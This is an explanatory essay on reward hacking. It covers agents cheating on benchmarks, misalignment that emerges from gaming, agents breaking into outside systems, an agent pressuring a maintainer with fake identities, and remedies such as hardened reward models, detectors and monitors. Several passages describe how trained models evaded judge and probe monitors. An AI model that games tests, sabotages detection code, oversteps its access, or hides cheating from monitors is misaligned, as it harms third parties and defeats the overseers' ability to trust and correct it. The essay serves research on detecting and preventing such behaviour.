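The benchmark also can't properly test the second half of the 10-hour example, in which skill makes honesty more rewarding, because honest work cannot pass several of its tests. The protein checker accepts only sequences that the researchers planted, and the jigsaw checker rejects the correct number of pieces. The agents don't know this at the start, but they keep failing until they give up or cheat.

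Some evidence suggests that the wording of a task affects how often agents cheat. Phan and colleagues repeated another researcher's chess test, which asked agents to beat the best chess programs, something no agent can do by its own play. When they changed one sentence to ask for chess ability against "other players", Astra's cheating fell from 90 percent of games to 15, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30 percent to none. Each condition had only 20 games, but the drop for Astra is too large to be due to chance.

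### From gaming to catastrophe

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that as people let AI systems automate more of society, the systems will have more ways to raise their scores. They also argued that in the worst case, a very powerful agent could optimize a flawed objective to an extreme without regard for human life. For a gamed proxy to lead to that outcome, it has to omit something vital, and the agent needs enough power to sacrifice it. The agent also has to keep optimizing long after the results have turned bad, without anyone stopping it in time. The boat-racing agent optimized relentlessly, but it had no power outside its game.

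Even extreme optimization of a flawed proxy is not always harmful. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines when it is harmful, using a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the things people value compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of those things. Maximizing the proxy then drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level. If anything omitted were still above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes.

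In Neth's example, people value happiness, x, and beauty, y, and want the highest total, x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness gives x = 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, maximizing this bad proxy still leaves people better off, because the total rises from 4 to 4.25.

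Neth's condition for harm, which he calls Actual Balance, is that the world now has more than the minimum of something the proxy omits, and that any possible world with only the minimum of it would be worse than the present one. This seems plausible for a proxy that ignores clean air, for example. Neth thinks it explains the harm better than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, which guarantees harm only if the omitted things can fall low enough, and which rules out any limit to how bad the world can get. But his result concerns only the long run and does not show how soon the harm would come. It also assumes that the optimizer controls the relevant resources, and Neth accepts that a lack of control might prevent the harm.

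Harm can also fall short of catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure the difference on a scale between two reference points. The upper point is how well things would go if nobody deployed the agent, and the lower point is how well they would go if events were unrelated to human preferences, as in an arbitrary rearrangement of the world. A robot that breaks a vase leaves people slightly below the upper point, while an agent that undid most of what people have built would leave them near the lower one. A car stuck on a ramp is much closer to the broken vase.

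The most developed argument that extreme optimization would end in catastrophe is in an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). They consider an agent that maximizes a fixed objective based only on outcomes, and prove that a safe objective must contain at least D/p bits about what its designer wants. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, and D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. In their model, random behavior is harmless and the danger comes from competence, which supports Hendrycks. They also prove that, under mild conditions, an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better than no agent.

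Whether the bound is worrying depends on the numbers. If p is one in a million and D is 2.3 bits, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues reach millions of terabytes by assuming that the designer must specify millions of acceptable outcomes and that each takes terabytes to specify. Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. They relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but learning about one group still gives no information about the others. People and neural networks generalize much better than that, so the theorem is better evidence that the danger is possible than that it is likely.

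The theorem may not apply to today's systems. Developers usually train a model with rewards and then freeze it, so the deployed model is not explicitly maximizing anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether frozen models might behave as if they were maximizing something.

The evidence on power and oversight is mixed. Phan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation with reduced safeguards, compromised research infrastructure and then broke into another company's systems. Reward gaming contributed to the incident, which caused real harm outside the test, but the reduced safeguards make it a poor guide to normal use. Anthropic found that agents in training had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, and it rolled back the training run. Oversight worked in that case, though the behavior was fairly easy to see.

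### Whether gaming spreads

Gaming could also become dangerous without extreme optimization, if a model that learns to cheat on its tasks also learns to misbehave in other ways. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in their 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew the model could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. For example, it cooperated with malicious users, and when the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of cases.

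When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with bad character in general, and that being given permission broke that association. The researchers had picked vulnerable tasks and supplied the cheating methods, so the experiment shows that gaming can lead to other misbehavior, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

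Two other training studies cited by Phan and colleagues support the same conclusion. In a 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues, rewarding models for simple forms of gaming sometimes led them to tamper with their own reward. In a 2026 study by Richard Qi and colleagues, agents trained in deliberately vulnerable environments learned to attack third parties' systems in simulations to get a higher reward. If such results hold in ordinary training, even a proxy that omits nothing vital could be dangerous, because a model could learn harmful behavior by gaming it.

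## The proposed remedies and how well they work

Hendrycks proposes three kinds of remedy: making the proxy harder to exploit, watching the optimizer for signs of gaming, and giving the optimizer a better objective. The example of the agent with 10 hours to spend shows how the first two could work even if they are imperfect.

That agent earns 10 points by working honestly, or 18 by gaming if it finds a loophole in 4 hours. Hardening the proxy raises k, the number of hours the search takes. If the developers close the easy loophole and the next one takes 7 hours to find, gaming earns only 9 points, and the agent works honestly. The developers could instead leave the loophole open and add a monitor that catches half of all gaming and cancels the points it earned. Gaming then earns 9 points on average, which is less than the 10 from honest work.

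However, even with the monitor, honest work earns only slightly more than gaming. If the monitor also cancels one honest result in ten by mistake, honest work averages 9 points, the same as gaming. An agent that finds the loophole in 2 hours would earn 24 points by gaming without the monitor and 12 with it, so it would still game the proxy. Unless honest work also becomes more rewarding, the defense has to improve as agents get better at finding loopholes.

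### Hardening the proxy

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues called for adversarially robust reward models and regular tests for loopholes. Hendrycks and Mazeika said the aim was to make bad behavior harder, which they thought more realistic than looking for a perfect defense. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that if gaming becomes difficult enough, an optimizer may have to pursue the objective properly.

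The usual method is adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that a model gets wrong and then train it on them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning system that finds such inputs for leading reward models without human guidance. Training on these inputs made the reward models more robust to gaming, and language models trained with those reward models performed better.

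*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The two models drifted less from their original behavior when trained against hardened reward models, and another language model, acting as judge, tended to prefer their answers. High-strength adversarial training had no detectable advantage over medium strength in the judge's preferences. These are useful tests because the optimizer trained against the hardened proxy and could have found new loopholes in it. But the judge is also a proxy, and it may miss some of the same flaws as the reward model.

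*HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark for loophole testing, made up of 1,203 pairs, each matching a good answer with one that games the score. The pairs cover 13 patterns of gaming, and eight reward models failed severely on some of these patterns. The paper also offers a repair that needs no retraining. It identifies directions in a reward model's internal activity that are associated with gaming, then edits the final scoring step to respond less to them. This made the models more robust and preserved their general ability. However, the pairs are fixed, so a good result doesn't show how a repaired model would perform against an optimizer that searches for new mistakes.

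Hendrycks and Woodside raise an objection to their own proposal, which is that making models more robust can make them perform worse. Adversarial training greatly reduced the ordinary accuracy of image classifiers, and even for handwritten digits no model had reached human robustness when they wrote. They replied that researchers were gradually reducing this loss in performance. The newer results support them, at least for reward models, since *HARVE* preserved general ability and adversarial training improved the resulting language models.

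They also mention the objection that any two intelligent agents able to reason about each other will collude, so a robust proxy wouldn't help against an agent it was colluding with. They don't answer this directly, but say elsewhere in the post that research on honesty and transparency would make collusion harder. The objection seems too strong in claiming this of any two agents, since a reward model that only outputs a score has little opportunity to collude. It is more convincing when the overseer is a capable agent that can communicate and plan.

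### Training against many plausible proxies

Developers can also avoid relying on a single proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assumed that the true reward could be any function with a given correlation with the proxy under a baseline policy. They then trained the agent to do as well as possible under whichever of these functions gave it the lowest reward.

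Let p be how far the agent raises the average proxy reward above the baseline, in standard deviations, and let D measure how far its behavior has moved from the baseline. The average true reward then rises by at least

r·p − √(1 − r²) · √(D − p²),

also in standard deviations. Suppose that r is 0.6 and p is 1. If D is 1.25, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.2. If D is 2, it gives −0.2, so the true reward could have fallen. The same rise in the proxy is therefore safer when it comes from a small change in behavior.

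Liu and colleagues tested the method in five settings, including a language-model task and the traffic, Covid and insulin simulations from Pan and colleagues' study. It gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that keeps an agent close to a baseline while it optimizes one proxy. In the language-model task, it also did better in the worst case than an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models.

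The agent could adapt during training, but only against reward functions in the assumed set. The guarantee also fails if the agent does things that the baseline never does. This gap is serious because the boat-racing agent found its lagoon by playing in a way that people normally don't. Designers also rarely know the correlation r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose the one with the best worst-case result, which is practical but doesn't reveal the real correlation.

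### Watching the optimizer

Anomaly detection automatically flags inputs or behavior unlike those seen before. In his 2023 talk, Hendrycks argued that systems often behave unusually when they game a proxy, so a detector could refer them to a person or make them switch to a cautious fallback policy.

When the proxy is human approval, a system can game it by deceiving people. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also proposed research on making models honest, meaning that they assert only what they believe. An honest model can still be wrong, but its answers show an overseer what it believes. They suggested looking for inconsistent answers, which show that a model has asserted something it doesn't believe, and building systems to check claims that would take people too long to verify. Hendrycks and Woodside conceded that the honesty tools of the time were fragile, and that researchers had mostly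 tested them on models prompted to lie.

Pan and colleagues ran an early test of anomaly detection in 2022. They used three detectors to classify 74 policies from the traffic and Covid simulations as acceptable or problematic, by comparing each policy's choices with those a trusted policy would have made in the same situations. They measured how often a detector gave a random problematic policy a higher anomaly score than a random acceptable one, where guessing would give 50 percent. The results ranged from 45.2 to 88.9 percent, and each detector fell below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks. On the Covid task, one detector scored 45.2 percent and another 88.1, so a developer would have needed to know in advance which one to use.

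Later detectors have done better, though on different tests. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested six detectors in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. On 2,156 episodes that experts had labeled, the detectors together caught 81.7 percent of the gaming, and 78.4 percent of their alarms were correct. In controlled experiments, countermeasures reduced gaming by up to 54.6 percent and lowered performance by 9.1 percent. Shihab and colleagues warn that such results are harder to achieve in practice, partly because agents adapt. Another difficulty is that two of the six detectors compare the proxy with the true objective, and developers who can measure the true objective that well could often train on it directly.

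Detection has also become cheaper. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a network of about 14 million parameters on recordings of AI agents doing computer tasks. The network caught 83 percent of the cheating when its threshold was set to flag 5 percent of the honest runs, compared with 71 percent for a large language model acting as judge. The researchers estimated its cost per recording at roughly a ten-thousandth of the judge's.

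Much of this performance came from the agents' written reasoning, as the next table shows. The AUC is the same kind of measure Pan and colleagues used, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | AUC | Cheating caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with the agent's reasoning | 0.947 | 83.0% |
| Trained with the reasoning, tested without it | 0.621 | 8.5% |
| Trained and tested without the reasoning | 0.763 | 22.8% |

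This detector would usually miss an agent that cheated without writing down its plans. The recordings were fixed, so no agent had a chance to learn to do this. The cheating agents had also been told to cheat, and agents that cheat on their own initiative may leave different traces.

When cheating is rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 runs involve cheating. At the rates Belenky and colleagues found, the detector would catch 83 of them and flag 495 honest runs, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that operators who get too many false alarms become tired of responding to them.

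### Monitors that the optimizer can learn to evade

A monitor's verdict is a proxy for whether the work was honest. If developers use it to set rewards, training will push the model to exploit the monitor's mistakes too. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, while monitors checked for gaming and triggered penalties.

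In their main experiment, the model wrote computer programs and earned most of its reward for passing tests. It could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. One kind of monitor was a much larger language model that read and judged the program. The other was a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of cheating. With either kind, most training runs ended in cheating, even though the monitors had been highly accurate before training.

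The model evaded the two kinds of monitor differently. When the monitor was the judge, the share of cheating answers with explanations after the code rose from 5 to 29 percent, and the share with printed, labeled test cases rose from 5 to 21 percent. These additions made the cheating look more like ordinary work, but each correlated only very weakly with the judge's errors, so they probably account for only part of the evasion. When the monitor was the probe, the model first settled on forms of cheating that the probe already missed. Later, the model's internal activity shifted, making the probe less likely to recognize the same text as cheating.

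Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. Simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time worked at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors have no pattern, so the model couldn't learn to exploit them. This supports Hendrycks's emphasis on robustness, because a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how long it will keep working during training.

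The simulation also matches the arithmetic of the 10-hour example. With the 90-percent monitor, cheating earned an expected 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25, even though the model solved only about 35 percent of the problems. Adding easier problems also reduced cheating, consistent with the example, because honest work then earns points more often.

Some designs did better. Probes trained on examples of the exact cheating method prevented it completely when the researchers repeated the training runs that had supplied the examples. In new runs the probes still suppressed cheating, but the model's internal activity again shifted in ways that evaded them. More capable judges lost less of their accuracy during training. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed cheating but also led to more evasion. Applying these lessons, Wong and colleagues built monitors for two other tasks,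 medical advice and biography writing, and some of them reduced gaming to its level before training. The experiments used a small model, so it's unclear whether the same designs would work against a much stronger one.

Human review, which Hendrycks suggests, avoids part of this problem. If an alarm leads a person to investigate and does not change the reward, training does not directly reward the system for evading the monitor. But if developers keep adjusting the training until the alarms stop, they may still end up selecting a system that cheats unnoticed.

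Hendrycks and Woodside also list the objection that detection may come too late to stop a rogue system. They answer that detectors should catch such systems while the harm they do is small, and that tripwires could expose systems not yet considered safe. This is a good answer for agents in training, where developers can stop the run. It is weaker for an agent with wide access to the outside world, especially since Pan and colleagues found that behavior can change abruptly.

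### Improving the objective

Hardening and monitoring don't help much if the proxy omits something important. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore proposed value learning, which means building better approximations of what people value. For example, a recommendation system could aim at wellbeing instead of engagement, using a model of what people find pleasant that doesn't copy their cognitive biases.

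Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather train models on lasting values, such as knowledge and friendship, than on people's preferences about tasks. Users generally prefer more intelligent models, so training on their preferences may make a model more capable without making it safer. Hendrycks and Woodside add that such preferences are a poorer guide if the world changes drastically.

The health-care case shows that a better target can help, but nobody was gaming that system, and illness is easier to measure than happiness. People are poor at forecasting their own wellbeing, and they soon get used to improvements. A wellbeing score would also be a proxy. If a platform based the score on surveys, its ranking system might learn to show people something cheerful just before each survey.

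Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested having agents balance many values, so that none dominates the rest. Neth's example of happiness and beauty shows why this could help even if the weights are wrong. The best attainable total is 6.64, and optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness yields 4.25. Counting beauty at half its proper weight raises that to 6.47, and counting it at a tenth raises it to 5.05. Including a value at all may therefore matter more than weighting it correctly. But the calculation assumes that the optimizer can't fake either value. If it could raise the beauty score without creating beauty, the extra term would give it another loophole.

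Hendrycks and Woodside's version of this idea is an automated "moral parliament", in which models representing different ethical views and stakeholders judge a proposed action together and refer uncertain cases to people for help. They argue that this variety would make the system harder to game. Earlier research on reward ensembles suggests a more modest benefit. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports that such ensembles have been found to slow gaming but not prevent it. Combining judges is most useful when they make different mistakes, but models trained on similar data may make many of the same ones.

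Objectives can also go out of date, a problem that value clarification addresses. For example, people may have to decide how to respond if many of them spend most of their time talking to chatbots. Hendrycks and his colleagues wanted AI systems to help with such philosophical questions. As first steps, they suggested training systems to do well in a philosophy olympiad and to predict the influence of past philosophical papers.

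When Hendrycks and Woodside wrote their post, they knew of nobody working on this, and they rated it as hard to make progress on. They list several objections:

- Moral philosophy may not make progress, or may offer no useful guidance.
- People may not trust moral conclusions that come from a machine.
- More intelligent systems may become good philosophers without special effort.

They answer only the last, noting that highly intelligent, educated people are not especially good at reasoning about vague abstractions. They also acknowledge that moral decision-making by AI could reduce people's influence over ethical questions. A simpler form of value clarification avoids most of these problems. People could review a proxy regularly and change it when behavior or values have shifted, with AI systems only pointing out inconsistencies.

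### Limiting the damage

The 2023 chapter on rogue AIs ends by suggesting technical research on robust proxies, honesty and transparency, along with limits on use that would help even if proxy gaming continued. Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed keeping AI systems out of high-risk settings until their developers had conclusively shown that they were safe. They also proposed that systems not accept open-ended goals that require a lot of action in the real world, such as making as much money as possible, and that no one use them where shutting them down would cause severe harm, as in critical infrastructure.

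The chapter also recommended an off-switch shared by countries including the United States, Britain and China. It proposed making cloud companies legally liable for hosting unsafe agents, but acknowledged that this would do little if an agent could easily get around the companies' monitoring.

These measures aim to keep gaming from leading to catastrophe. An agent with a flawed proxy can't sacrifice things it has no power over, and people can stop it more easily if they don't depend on it. The measures also don't require anyone to find every loophole or measure human values correctly. Their main weakness is commercial and military pressure. Hendrycks and Woodside said that AI systems designed to avoid gaining power would be less valuable economically and especially in war.

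Restrictions on use would also have to cover testing. Wong and colleagues mention a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which an agent running the model Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure an open-source maintainer, who was not part of the test, to accept malicious code.
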